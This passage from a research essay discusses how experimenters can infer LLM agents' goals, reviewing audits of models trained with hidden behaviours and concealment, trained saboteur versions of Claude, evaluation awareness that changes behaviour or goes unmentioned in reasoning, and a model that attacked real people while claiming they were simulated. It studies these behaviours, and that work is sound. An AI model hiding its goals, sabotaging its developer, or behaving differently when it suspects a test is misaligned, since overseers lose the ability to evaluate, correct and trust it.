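The model that Abels and colleagues fitted to LLM play makes assumptions about how agents choose. Its precision parameter can't be negative, which rules out in advance an agent that systematically prefers worse options. Its priors also favor agents that usually plan ahead and rarely choose at random. Even so, Abels and colleagues note that a low contribution to a shared fund could mean that an agent gives little weight to others, plans only one step ahead, or discounts future benefits. Their estimates reflect this uncertainty, but if an agent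 has a systematic bias that the model leaves out, the estimates may still attribute that bias to the agent's goals.

An experimenter can also rewrite an LLM agent's mandate, which nobody can do with a minister's. If the research agent is told to seek a low training share and its votes reverse, it doesn't simply vote for the higher figure whatever its goal. The votes would still fit an agent that adopts the opposite of every mandate and then chooses the worst option for that opposite goal. Few people would believe that explanation, but rejecting it requires an assumption because the votes alone can't rule it out.

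Interpretability research looks for the computations inside a model that produce its behaviour. Suppose researchers found an internal signal that tracked the other side's points, and A stopped making unnecessary concessions when they suppressed it. That would be better evidence of concern for the other side than any number of settlements. They would still have to rule out that the signal represented A's belief about which offers its opponent would accept, since suppressing that belief could also change the concessions.

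### Audits of planted goals

Nobody knows the true goals of an ordinary LLM, so researchers test methods for finding goals on LLMs they have trained to have a known goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such LLMs, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the LLMs not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each LLM and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

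The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts with ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another LLM write many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that examined the target's internal workings helped with some LLMs, but none did as well overall as the best conversational tools. Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

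Of the planted behaviours, deference to users is the closest to a desire to please the other side. The investigator identified it in only 17 of 64 attempts with conversation alone, but in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of long automated conversations with the target. A desire to please may only become visible over several turns, so experimenters should be wary of ruling it out from single questions.

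Audits also worked better when researchers had planted the behaviour by training the LLM on documents describing it than when they had used examples of it. A default preference that arises during ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than a behaviour planted in either way.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work. They also included two harmless versions without this training, to check whether the audit raised false alarms. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher correctly classified all five versions within a two-hour limit. The auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

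The transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, but the auditor lost it by averaging its scores and summarizing thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. An experimenter with hundreds of negotiations should also read the runs where the forecast was furthest off, because an agent may reveal in one message a goal that doesn't show in the average settlement. These saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, though, so the result is weak evidence about agents that hide their aims.

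The experimenter could check the negotiation tests with a similar trial. A colleague would train a preference for agreement into some copies of A, and the experimenter would try to identify the trained copies from role swaps and scripts. If that fails, the tests aren't sensitive enough to support conclusions about LLMs with unknown goals.

### Agents that recognize a test

All these experiments rely on an agent behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. An agent that reacts to monitoring may also react to testing, and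 a game about a fictional packaging rule with points for each month is not hard to recognize as an experiment.

An agent can suspect a test and still behave normally, and the effect of suspicion differs between LLMs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming task that tempts LLMs to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) similarly reports that removing an LLM's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

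cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, based on readings of the LLM's internal state. But Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the LLM's behaviour, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they realized that they were being evaluated.

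An agent's written reasoning may not reveal its suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. According to 凤凰网科技, recent LLMs are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. AISI had no data on how often they do this in ordinary use.

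To test whether a forecast failed because A recognized a test, the experimenter can run the same negotiation after telling A that it is a benchmark, without telling A this, and in a realistic office setting with emails and calendars. If A concedes eight points when told and two in the office setting, the test probably accounts for much of its generosity. If it concedes eight in all three versions, it may be generous everywhere, or it may have recognized the test every time. The experimenter should therefore estimate how often A suspects a test in each version, for example by asking a separate copy of A that has read the same transcript.

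An agent's behaviour can be evidence about its goals even when the agent suspects that the situation isn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI evaluation in which the LLM tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repetitions, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the LLM believes that it is in a simulation. Similarly, an agent that gives away its user's points and explains that the negotiation was only a game may do the same with a real budget.
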